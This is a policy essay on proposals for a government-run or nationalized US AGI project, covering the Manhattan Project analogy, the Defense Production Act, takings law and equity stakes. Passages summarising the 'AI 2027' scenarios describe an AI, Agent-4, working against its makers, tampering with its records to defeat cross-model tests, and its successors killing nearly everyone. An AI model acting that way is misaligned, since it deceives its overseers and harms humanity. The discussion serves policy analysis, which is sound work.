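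Secrecy also kept Congress from supervising the project. Stine reports that the Secretary of War discouraged members who asked about it, and that in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department essentially a "blank check" while knowing almost nothing about what the money would buy. The original estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but the project eventually cost $2.2 billion, almost 15 times as much, over a somewhat longer period.

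### From comparison to proposal

RAND's 2023 scenario paper included sole US government control of AI as one of four possibilities to plan for. A year later, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that something like it was inevitable. In *IV. The Project*, part of his long online essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected Washington to behave as it had with Covid in early 2020, when officials ignored the danger until it was close and then spent trillions of dollars. The trigger might be a model that helped novices make biological weapons, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the AI companies.

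The arrangement Aschenbrenner describes is looser than the wartime one. Researchers wouldn't have to become government employees. AI companies, cloud providers and the government might form a joint venture, and the companies' relationship with the Pentagon could resemble Boeing's. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and after the most dangerous period companies would be free to develop civilian products. He acknowledges in a footnote that this would be "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies aren't allowed to possess a finished nuclear weapon. He also rejects the wartime project's secrecy towards Congress and suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's main officials.

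Aschenbrenner expects companies to merge into the project "voluntarily". His quotation marks suggest that the companies would have little real choice, which would make the project a form of soft nationalization even if no shares changed hands.

Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have so far done worse than his technical ones. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked them in May 2026 and found that most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts were on track. But the companies hadn't merged, Congress hadn't appropriated trillions, and the democracies hadn't formed a coalition to build AGI. Some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later, so events haven't yet refuted the forecast.

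The idea soon reached official documents. In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, quotes that wording and notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The phrase sets a goal but doesn't specify who would own or run the program. In *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes the idea as mobilizing public and private talent around AI infrastructure. It also reports interest in multiyear contracts for leading AI companies, an arrangement that would fit the contractor model.

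President Trump's Genesis Mission, ordered on November 24, 2025, has even less in common with the Manhattan Project. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a government web page, describes the mission as a program to use AI for science that brings together companies, universities, 15 federal agencies and the Energy Department's national laboratories. Officials compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, according to *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within ten years by having AI propose hypotheses, design experiments and operate equipment.

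In July 2026 the Energy Department chose the first 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies only 19, though 157 companies take part in some way. Technology companies have also promised computing resources and money, but none of this gives the government control of a frontier model.

Critics noticed the difference. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post said the American state had gone from sovereign owner to "mere tenant" of technology companies. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI?* pointed out that the government owned the bomb, whereas Genesis builds a platform with private partners on commercial terms still to be settled. "Tenant" slightly understates the role of the national laboratories, which have their own supercomputers and scientific facilities, but it describes the government's position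 well when it needs a model that only a private company can supply.

### Company and government in "AI 2027"

The most detailed account of how a company might come under state control was written outside the defense institutions. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) follow a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AI systems take over AI research. They wrote the story by repeatedly asking what would happen next, then added a second, more hopeful ending.

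OpenBrain's relationship with the government begins in late 2026 with a Defense Department contract for hacking, data analysis and research. In February 2027, the company shows officials a model almost as good as the best human hackers. It wants good relations with the executive branch because no one else could still stop it. A staffer drafts a memo with options from business as usual to full nationalization. Technology executives warn that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". The president listens to them and only adds security requirements to the contract.

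China steals the model anyway. The White House responds by putting military and intelligence personnel on OpenBrain's security team. In May a contract term requires everybody who works on the company's models to get a security clearance within two months, and some foreigners and people with suspect politics lose their positions. So do employees sympathetic to AI safety, because officials fear they might become whistleblowers. By August the government is wiretapping staff. It also has a plan to seize the data centers of OpenBrain's American rivals under the Defense Production Act and give them to OpenBrain.

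In October somebody leaks a memo warning that the newest model, Agent-4, is working against its makers. The government expands the contract again to create an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but drops the idea after employees protest.

The story splits at the committee's vote on whether to keep using Agent-4. In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and by 2030 Agent-4's successors have killed nearly everyone. In the other, it votes 6–4 to slow down. The president then uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing from 20 to 50 percent. The rival chief executives accept token payments and seats in the new leadership. Kokotajlo and colleagues call this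 soft nationalization.

Until that last step, the government gains most of its influence by amending one contract. It gets a say over security, then over staff, then over whether the company may use its own model, all without buying a share. Kokotajlo and colleagues aren't confident that a contract is the most likely route and say they chose one to be concrete. They also recognize that their merger is easy because the government buys the chief executives' cooperation. If the executives resisted, they write, it would be a "huge political and legal nightmare".

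The Pentagon had contracts with AI companies by mid-2025, earlier than in the story. When Anthropic refused some of the terms, the Pentagon excluded it, and the dispute went to court. In the story, the government never excludes OpenBrain, which never refuses it anything important. The story's security clearances also come implausibly fast, since contractors' Top Secret cases have recently taken about four times as long on average.

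China's AI program is the closest thing to a Manhattan Project in "AI 2027". From mid-2026, Beijing nationalizes AI research, gathers its best scientists under one company and builds a huge data center for them at a nuclear power plant. This makes the program harder to spy on and sabotage, but doesn't make up for China's shortage of chips. In August 2027, China still has half as much computing power as OpenBrain.

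The leading company welcomes consolidation in the first story but loses by it in a later version, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). This scenario starts with three American companies only a month apart, on the grounds that the real race looked that close at the start of 2026. Two of them merge voluntarily. The president then uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to the merged company, after tests suggest that OpenBrain's models are untrustworthy. A plan that relies on the leading company's cooperation would therefore have to work before anyone knew which company officials would favor.

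### The argument from analogy

The case for a government-run project rests on four premises:

1. Advanced AI will be a single decisive capability, as the atomic bomb was.
2. A hostile rival is close behind.
3. Private companies can't secure the work or pay for it.
4. The state can run it.

Aschenbrenner compares AGI to nuclear weapons rather than the internet, and thinks a lead of months could decide a war. Lawfare published the opposite view, that AGI will be a general-purpose technology, useful across the economy, and that treating it as a "wonder weapon" is a mistake inherited from the Manhattan Project. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, similarly argues that if AI is an input to thousands of products, each of which also needs its own tools and infrastructure, a government can keep its military secrets without controlling the whole AI industry, as it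 can with most military technologies.

A reader who commented on *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* defended Aschenbrenner by arguing that a rival that steals a model's weights skips the hardest part of the work, and that electricity and aerospace have no equivalent. That is a good reason to guard the weights heavily, but a weaker reason for the state to direct the research, because a government can protect a lab without managing its researchers.

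The bomb's builders also knew what they were trying to make. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, argue that a crash program works only once researchers have divided a problem into parts that many teams can work on at the same time. Nuclear physics had reached that stage by 1942, with separate tasks such as enriching uranium and shaping explosives. If the United States had spent 40 percent of its output on the problem in 1932, it probably still wouldn't have had a bomb by 1935. The government has already made the mistake of funding AI too early, spending about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which pursued something like AGI long before anyone knew how to build it.

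In 2020, Levin and Maas took the absence of multibillion-dollar budgets at AI laboratories as a sign that nobody believed a sprint like the Manhattan Project could produce AGI. By that test, many investors now believe one could. But even if they are right, they could still disagree about what counts as AGI. It is clear whether a bomb has exploded, but participants in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise had trouble judging whether an American company that claimed to have AGI really had it.

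The United States started the Manhattan Project because it feared a German bomb, and in nearly every AI version the rival is China. The National Interest (2025) argued that China was the country applying the project's lessons to AI. A close rival makes speed valuable, but one project would not necessarily be faster than several competing companies. According to Lawfare, China can partly compensate for export controls by using many older chips, while the United States may have more trouble supplying enough energy. The US government could approve power plants faster without taking over AI labs.

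### Security and money

Aschenbrenner thinks the need for security alone is in some sense enough to require a government project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year's work on how to secure such a project, asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. RAND found, more cautiously, that companies may be unable to stop a determined state without government help, which supports part of this argument.

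But the government could help by setting compulsory standards or placing intelligence staff on a company's security team, as in "AI 2027". Putting all the work in one place also gives spies a single target. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union despite the Manhattan Project's Army security, isolated sites and secret budget.

Recent spending undercuts the claim that companies can't afford the work. By Stine's figures, the Manhattan Project took about 0.4 percent of US output in its most expensive year. The same share of today's output, roughly $30 trillion a year, would be $120 billion. Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft expected to invest as much as $320 billion in AI in 2025, or more than 1 percent of output. Even if nobody else spent anything in 2026, those four companies would have had to cut their investment by more than 60 percent for private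 spending to fall below the Manhattan Project's share.

Levin and Maas did a similar calculation in 2020 and got about $80 billion a year. They considered a program on that scale effectively beyond the private sector. Five years later, the four companies planned to spend an average of $80 billion each.

The federal commitment to Genesis is a little over $5 billion. If agencies spent all of it in a single year, it would be about 4 percent of what a project of the Manhattan Project's relative size would cost. Poneman (2024) had already concluded, in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, that a government can no longer hope to monopolize the technology as it did in the 1940s, because the main actors, the intellectual property and the investment in AI are private.

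These totals somewhat overstate the companies' research effort, because their data centers also serve customers and the companies duplicate one another's work. A single project could devote more chips to one model than any company could alone. The government might also have to pay if investors lose patience or if the next generation of data centers costs trillions, as Aschenbrenner expects, but it could do so through loans or contracts.

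### Whether the state could run it

Even Aschenbrenner isn't confident that a government project would be competent, and the history he cites gives reasons for doubt. After Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939, officials formed a committee that at first did very little. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000. For months in 1941, the same committee ignored a British finding that a bomb was possible. Aschenbrenner concludes that the government should start early this time, though the same evidence could suggest that it would again start late and badly.

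The Army succeeded once the project was under way, but it had advantages that an AI project would lack. The country was at war, and no trillion-dollar companies were competing to hire the scientists. CAISI already pays less than OpenAI for comparable work. An AI project would probably have to employ the companies' existing researchers and managers, many of whom could resign, and it might end up as much the same organization with a new chain of command.

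Aschenbrenner thinks that chain of command is worth having. He argues that without it, an unelected chief executive could control the most powerful military technology in the world, and he says the special governance structures AI companies designed for themselves "collapsed the first time they were tested". Gibbons also worries that individual executives could decide to release dangerous models. But she compares their power to the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, which most Americans are uncomfortable with, according to polls. Moving the decision from a chief executive to a president would make it more democratic but still leave it with one person.

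### Apollo and the energy programs

The usual alternative comparison is Apollo, which landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969. RAND's Two Moonshots exercise takes its name from the same idea. Congress funded Apollo openly, and the program was a contest for leadership in space rather than an effort to build a weapon. Stine puts its cost at $98 billion in 2008 dollars over 14 years, against $22 billion over five for the Manhattan Project. Annual spending on each peaked at 0.4 percent of national output, but Apollo's peak share of federal spending was higher, at 2.2 percent against 1 percent, because the wartime budget was much larger.

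A government that preferred this model could announce a public goal for AI and pay companies to reach it, and Congress could ask questions along the way. The goal would still need to be as clear as a Moon landing. Unlike AI, Apollo and the Manhattan Project both had the government as their main customer, so nobody had to worry about whether the product would sell.

Stine's third case, federal energy research after the oil crisis of 1973, is less famous but closer to AI in that respect. New energy technology had to succeed commercially, and policymakers also wanted it to be diverse and clean. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress created to support projects too risky for industry, had administrative problems and closed in 1986 after energy prices fell and the Reagan administration withdrew its support. AI companies are much keener to invest than energy companies were, but a national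 AI project would face similar conflicts among its goals. Officials would want a military lead, safe systems, economic growth and allies who didn't feel excluded, and a delay that helped with one of these could hurt another.

### Whether one project would be safer

Competing companies have a reason to skimp on safety, since each fears that pausing will let another overtake it. Aschenbrenner argues that a single American project would let the country "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow for a period when the situation changes every week and leaders have to make life-or-death decisions on ambiguous data. If the project also kept its weights secret, fewer terrorists and hostile states would get a powerful model.

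Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, accept some of these benefits but still oppose the project. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that believes AI on its present course is likely to cause human extinction. They compare a US National Project with three alternatives. "Light-Touch" resembles the present, with private development and little regulation. Under "Threat of Sabotage", countries slow each other down by threatening to attack rival AI projects. Under "Off Switch and Halt", which they prefer, countries build the ability to stop dangerous AI work worldwide and then use it.

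| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

By Barnett and Scher's ratings, moving from the present arrangement to a national project would greatly reduce misuse, increase the risk of war and of a lasting bad regime, and leave the risk of losing control of AI as high as before. The ratings are the judgments of two researchers with a strong prior view. They also depend on their definition of the project as a race to develop advanced AI and establish unilateral American control over AI worldwide. A national project that offered to share its benefits, or to negotiate limits with China, might deserve a lower rating for the risk of war.

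Their rating for loss of control is harder to avoid, because nobody learns how to make a laboratory's models safe by nationalizing it. For example, the same committee has the same powers and evidence in both endings of "AI 2027", and two changed votes would make the difference between survival and extinction. Several independent companies could at least make different mistakes, although if the technology is dangerous enough, one company's mistake might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

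Independent companies can also check one another. In the 2026 version of the story, the Energy Department has the rival companies' models test each other, and these tests help persuade the president to shut down Agent-4. A merged project would have no competitor's model to use. The check is far from perfect even in the story, where Agent-4 tampers with its records and leaves the human experts unsure. In "AI 2027", OpenBrain brings in dozens of outside specialists after the vote to slow down, before the president closes any rival project. A government could arrange access for outside specialists, or tests between rival models, without merging the companies.

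RAND has avoided taking either side. A RAND strategy paper, summarized in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), advises the United States to preserve its options, partly by learning more about who has computing power and by preparing "break-glass" plans for a crisis. A centralized project could be one such plan, for use if private development became too dangerous.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether centralization is wise, but warns that a careless project could harm national security more than the present arrangement does. She proposes that staff make a positive case for safety before each new stage, that both technicians and leaders be able to call an emergency pause, and that separate teams manage and measure the risks. Above all, she wants the project's leaders to remain willing to abandon the race if they find they can't build AGI safely.

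That would be difficult for an organization that exists to win. Fear of Germany had started the Manhattan Project, but the work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Army tested its first bomb about ten weeks later.

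## Compulsion and nationalization

If an AI company refused to join a government-run project, the government could order it to do certain things while leaving it in private hands, or nationalize it by taking both ownership and control. No state owns an AI company in RAND's 2025 scenarios, but nationalization is central to one of the four worlds that Pavel and colleagues described in 2023.

### RAND's four worlds

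In "U.S. Companies Lead the Way", a 2023 scenario by Pavel and colleagues, Washington continues to leave AI to private firms and buys their inventions afterwards. In their "Chinese Surprise", Huawei, Baidu and a Beijing research academy announce a breakthrough after democratic governments have played down Chinese progress for years. In "Great Power Public-Private Consortium", many governments fund a worldwide partnership of companies, universities and civil society groups, which share computing resources and test whether AI systems are reliable.

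In "U.S. Government Takeover," AI advances so fast that officials fear a catastrophe. The government, perhaps together with allies, abandons its light-handed approach to the software industry and seizes control of AI development through nationalization and comprehensive regulation. The United States and a few partners, such as the United Kingdom, end up monopolizing computing resources, data centers, advanced algorithms and talent. Pavel and colleagues expect that other governments would then start their own AI programs for fear of being left behind, which could lead to an arms race. The economies of countries that couldn't keep up would suffer.

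The experts consulted for the paper thought China was unlikely to produce a major advance because the United States was better at letting private companies innovate. A takeover would put that advantage at risk, but Pavel and colleagues don't discuss this. They also don't say how the government would get the legal authority, what it would pay the owners, or whether the researchers would stay.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

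American officials who want to compel a company often turn to the Defense Production Act (DPA), which dates from the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the DPA's three remaining titles. Under Title I, the president can make companies accept government contracts and perform them ahead of other work. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand the supply of critical goods. Title VII contains definitions and several smaller powers.

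None of these provisions lets the president take over a company. The original act had a title on requisitioning property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A president could use the remaining provisions to give the government priority over OpenAI's other customers.

Lawyers disagree about how much such a customer can demand. Rozenshtein (2026) examined the question in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the day after the Pentagon threatened to use the act against the company. The least controversial power is priority, which puts the government first in line for something a company already sells. Agencies use it regularly, including for software. Title I of the act also lets the president make a company accept a contract it doesn't want if it is able to fulfill it, and allocate materials, services and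 facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defense. Officials rationed aluminum and copper this way in the 1950s and redirected medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. Courts have had few chances to set limits on these broader powers.

Suppose a developer sells a model on the condition that nobody uses it for mass surveillance, and the president orders the company to supply it without that condition. The government would argue that it wants the same weights on different terms. The company would reply that the restriction is part of the service and that it sells no unrestricted version, so the government is demanding a new product.

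The distinction matters because the act doesn't clearly let the government demand products that a company doesn't make. Some agencies think the government has that power. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who thinks Congress would have needed to grant it explicitly. Commerce Department regulations also normally let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply. Rozenshtein still thinks the act's broad language about conditions arguably favors the government.

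An order to retrain the model to stop refusing certain requests would be harder for the government to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Government lawyers could point out that the act defines "services" to include developing critical technology. The company could answer that its choices in training a model are protected speech, a question no court has settled. The closest precedent is from 2015 and 2016, when the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused the request, but the FBI was relying on a much weaker law than the act.

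The act's scarcity requirement is another obstacle. The president must find that a material is scarce and essential to defense, and that the military can't get it without badly disrupting the civilian market. The chips that run a model can meet this test more easily than the model itself, because the Pentagon can use a copy of the weights without taking anything from other customers. The act therefore suits an order for computing time better than an order about what a model may do.

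President Biden's 2023 executive order used the information-gathering power in Title VII of the Defense Production Act to make developers tell the government about their training runs, safety tests and model weights. It didn't require them to change a model or sell one. The order still set a useful precedent for later presidents, because companies will now find it harder to argue that the act doesn't cover AI at all.

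The act might also have lapsed when a president needed it. Most of its powers lapsed for part of fall 2025, and Congress then extended them only to September 30, 2026. A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would renew them until 2031 but restrict Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That restriction might not limit a determined president much, because presidents declare national emergencies themselves.

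Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the administration was still directing money under the Defense Production Act in October 2026, including to a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. This doesn't establish that the powers to compel companies were in force, but it fits Grabow's complaint in *The Defense Production Act* (2026), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidizing industries they favor. On that record, an AI company could expect to receive funding under the act sooner than compulsory orders.

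### Emergency powers and the steel mills

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who has declared an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad can freeze property and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that the president could use this law, without asking Congress, to stop an AI company from moving its money or model weights overseas. The law is much less useful for a takeover, because it can keep a company from dealing with foreigners but doesn't transfer an American company's shares to the Treasury or put an official in charge of its research.

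The Supreme Court struck down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs in early 2026. Redwood Research thinks the ruling has little bearing on whether the government could use the same law to stop an AI company from leaving the country, because tariffs are taxes, while an order against moving assets is a prohibition.

A president with no law authorizing a takeover would have to rely on the powers of the office, and the Supreme Court rejected that approach in 1952. Steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, and President Truman feared that the army would run short of weapons. He ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills as managers for the United States.

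The Court ruled six to three against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president needed authority from the Constitution or an act of Congress to seize the mills, and Truman could point to neither. Five years earlier, Congress had considered and rejected letting the government seize plants to settle labor disputes. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion, now more influential than Black's, that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress.

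The Defense Production Act's requisition title was in force in 1952, but Truman hadn't used it, and his lawyers told the Court that its procedures were too cumbersome for the emergency. Congress let the title expire the next year, so a president who seized an AI company today would have even less law to rely on than Truman did. The company would cite the expiry as evidence that Congress didn't want presidents to have this power. Government lawyers could answer that letting a power lapse is different from forbidding it, but they would still need another legal basis for the seizure.

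The steel ruling might protect an AI company less well than it protected the mills. The government held the mills for about eight weeks and then returned them in working order. In that time it could easily copy an AI company's model weights, and a court that later ordered the company's return couldn't be sure that every copy had been deleted. To prevent this, a judge would have to block the seizure within hours or days.

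### What the government would have to pay

Congress could supply the missing authority by passing a law. The government would still have to pay, because the Fifth Amendment forbids it to take private property for public use without "just compensation". Courts usually measure this by the property's fair market value at the time of the taking. In a 1984 case about the chemical company Monsanto, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. The government would therefore probably have to pay even if it took only a company's model weights and training methods.

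Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in a funding round that closed in March 2026, according to reporting quoted in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026). The United States has lately spent roughly $1 trillion a year on defense, so buying out OpenAI's owners at that valuation would cost about 85 percent of a year's defense spending, before any spending on chips or researchers. It would cost 57 percent of the $1.5 trillion defense budget that President Trump was requesting in early December 2026, according to Cohen (2026) in *BGOV Budget*. The Pentagon's fiscal year 2027 request for all Defense Production Act programs, about $30.4 billion, would cover less than 4 percent of the price.

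RAND's takeover scenario involves a monopoly, so the government would have to buy OpenAI's competitors too. Anthropic was valued at $380 billion in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026). At those prices, the two companies would together cost $1.23 trillion, and there has since been talk of trillion-dollar valuations for both. Google DeepMind has no market price of its own because it belongs to Alphabet, and separating it from the rest of Google would take years of appraisal and legal work.

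A court might arrive at a different figure. A funding-round valuation applies the price a few investors paid for new shares to every share in the company, and the whole company might sell for less. Talk of nationalization would also frighten buyers, but courts generally disregard changes in value caused by the government's own project, so officials shouldn't be able to lower the price by threatening a company first.

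Buying only a 51 percent stake in OpenAI would cost about $435 billion at the March price. The government could also take a company temporarily and pay something like rent, though it might owe more than that. During the Second World War, the Army took over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years, and the Supreme Court later held that the owner deserved compensation for lost customers as well as for the use of the equipment. An AI company whose business customers had moved to a competitor would have a similar but much larger claim.

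### Whether the staff would stay

The compensation would reflect what the company was worth before the seizure. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a leading AI company, argues that the government would end up with something worth much less. Nobody has a dependable recipe for a frontier model, jhallard says, and much depends on the judgment of a few specialists and on unwritten ways of working together.

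Those specialists are also unusually free to leave. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and many of the most important researchers are already rich. Some chose their employer on principle, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI over safety. If the government forced such a company to remove a model's safeguards, jhallard expects people to stop working late and start writing cautious memos. Three or four essential researchers would then resign, and the company would have to reorganize without them. Investors would lower the company's valuation, customers would go elsewhere, and the government would end up controlling a company that was no longer at the frontier.

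A seized model would lose value quickly. By jhallard's estimate, other companies would overtake it within a quarter, and within a year it might be worse than what hobbyists could run at home. Meta's experience suggests that rebuilding a team is hard. Meta paid some researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind tens of millions of dollars, but it still hadn't caught up when jhallard was writing in 2026. If the know-how belongs to a team that works well together, a seizure could destroy that knowledge without any competitor acquiring it.

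This is a thought experiment about a single uncooperative company, and each stage depends on the one before. Employees might react differently in a real emergency. Many physicists at Los Alamos worked for the Army because they feared Germany, and AI researchers who were just as afraid of China, or of their own models, might stay.

The usual reply to the argument about staff is that AI companies have nowhere to go. Redwood Research points out that Microsoft, Amazon and Google keep almost all their AI data centers in the United States, and that the president can use export controls to prevent a company from moving its chips. Banks that want to do business in America would have to refuse money from a company that fled. A company could not hide a move involving hundreds or thousands of employees. The employees' knowledge alone probably wouldn't be enough to compete with the American companies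 that remained.

That is a good argument against a company's threat to emigrate, but it doesn't answer jhallard. Redwood Research itself thinks individuals could probably leave with their own money. They could also stay in San Francisco and join a competitor, found a company or retire. Unless it conscripted them, the government couldn't order them back to work, because the Constitution prohibits involuntary servitude. Nationalizing every leading developer at once would cost well over $1 trillion and stop employees from leaving for a competitor, but they could still retire.

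The two arguments together suggest that a seizure would be more likely to slow American AI than to move it to another country. Even so, a disruption of about seven months would erase American companies' lead over their Chinese competitors, going by jhallard's estimate for early 2026.

The employees' power may not last, because AI companies are trying to automate as much of their own research as they can. jhallard thinks a company run by 15 executives with mostly automated research would be far easier to control than one that depends on 200 irreplaceable people. Governments know how to pressure executives. A government that waited might therefore get workable control without a mass resignation, but it would have to hold off during the years when it was most worried.

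How much the staff matter also depends on what the government wants. In RAND's takeover world, officials fear a catastrophe. To stop a dangerous model, they would need control of the computers and the weights, and it would hardly matter if the researchers resigned. But they could do this by ordering the model shut down, without buying the company. Ownership is more useful to a government that wants to keep building AI, and that government needs the researchers. The arms race that Pavel and colleagues predict would put Washington in this position.

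### Who favors public ownership

Few of the people who called for public ownership in 2026 wanted it for the sake of an arms race. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) propose it as a rescue if investors give up on the two companies. They think the companies may never make a lasting profit, because frontier models are expensive to train and lose their value within months, while Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only slightly worse. They want the government to turn the companies into public agencies, with research continuing in something like a national laboratory and the data centers operating like water or electricity utilities.

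Schneier and Sanders expect public ownership to make the models more transparent and free of advertisers' influence, and they would aim for ordinary usefulness instead of AGI. Waiting for a company to collapse would also solve most of the problem of compensating its owners, who would have little left to sell. Staffing would still be a problem. Schneier and Sanders would bring pay into line with the civil service and let anyone who objected leave, relying on the researchers' commitment to the companies' original missions. That plan is reasonable for an agency that wants to provide a useful public service, but poor for a government that needs to stay ahead of China.

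In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the national-security journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to take the AI companies while they are still valuable and pay nothing for them. He considers AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few rich men and regards its ownership as a question of sovereignty. He cites an Anthropic researcher who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Fear of catastrophe also prompts the government takeover in RAND's scenario, but Ackerman is writing for the American left and is as worried about jobs and political power as about extinction.

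Ackerman's plan would use the Defense Production Act. The act has had no title authorizing requisition since 1953, and the Fifth Amendment requires payment regardless of what Congress passes, so his plan would need a constitutional amendment or a very different Supreme Court. He wrote partly to correct readers who had read an earlier column as a call for a bailout, and he acknowledged that he hadn't known how much France paid owners when it nationalized companies in the 1980s.

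In 2024 the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group, published *The National Security Case for Public AI*, by Sitaraman and Pascal. It recommends that the government build its own data centers, train its own models and hire its own experts, without seizing private companies. Those companies would keep operating, but the government would regulate them like utilities. For example, a cloud provider might have to stay out of model development, and a developer might have to serve all customers on equal terms.

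Sitaraman and Pascal argue mainly that when a government depends on one or two suppliers, those suppliers can raise prices or refuse service, and a single executive's opinions can affect foreign policy. They give the example of Elon Musk, who withheld Starlink satellite service from a Ukrainian attack. A government with its own model could use it when a company refused a contract term, and would have less reason to punish the company.

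The difficulty with a public model is scale. Sitaraman and Pascal describe an Energy Department AI program with a budget request of $455 million as a step in the right direction but not nearly ambitious enough. That sum is about 0.14 percent of the $320 billion that four technology companies expected to invest in AI in 2025. A public model far behind the frontier could still be very useful for veterans' benefits or classified analysis, but if officials believed they needed the best model, they would still depend on the companies.

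Opponents object to partial ownership as well as full nationalization. Adam Thierer argues against both in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He calls outright government ownership "hard" nationalization and equity stakes or profit-sharing "soft" nationalization. Researchers in 2024 had used the latter term more broadly, for a gradual build-up of government control. Thierer argues that competition is how an economy discovers which ideas work, and that officials who co-owned AI companies would end up deciding which firms and technical approaches deserved support. He also worries about freedom of speech if the state controls systems that so many people use for information.

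Thierer prefers broad taxes and general regulation. This is a strong answer to those who want public ownership to share the profits, because a tax raises money without giving officials a reason to protect one company from its competitors. It answers the security argument less well, since a tax won't keep foreign spies away from model weights or guarantee the Pentagon a supplier. Ordinary regulation might do some of that, but rules strict enough to do all of it would begin to resemble the control that Thierer opposes.

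### Equity stakes and the bills in Congress

In June 2026, President Trump presented a government stake in AI companies as a way to share wealth. He said it would "create almost a partnership with the American public" and announced a meeting with 12 or 15 executives about giving something back. "If we do that, the public will become very rich," he added, in remarks that Techdirt reproduces. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who usually opposes Trump, had proposed that the government own half of the large AI companies.

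The 5 percent stake that OpenAI suggested would be worth $42.6 billion at the March valuation, or about $125 for each American. For 5 percent stakes to provide $10,000 per person, the AI companies would need a combined value of about $68 trillion, more than twice the country's annual output. Sanders's 50 percent stake would be worth ten times as much as a 5 percent stake. If the shares carried votes, the government could also block almost anything the other owners wanted.

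Techdirt's Mike Masnick describes the proposed stake as a payment to Trump for not attacking the companies and asks who would bear the loss if their inflated prices fell. Pavel and colleagues suggested in a 2023 paper that governments could "buy a seat at the table" by offering companies economic incentives in return for influence. Under OpenAI's offer, the company would be the one paying.

A proposal in Congress comes closer to the takeover in RAND's scenario, though it is only a discussion draft. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released the nearly 300-page draft, called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, in March 2026. According to her office's summary, Title VI would create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Energy Department to test advanced systems and collect data on them. *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), a hostile review from the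 Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, objects that the draft also directs the department to study nationalization.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced that September, includes a program of the same name in the same department. The program would propose options for government oversight, including nationalization, in case artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. Blackburn became a cosponsor the following March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026). The article suggests that her seat on the responsible committee might help the bill get a hearing, but that industry opposition could still stop it.

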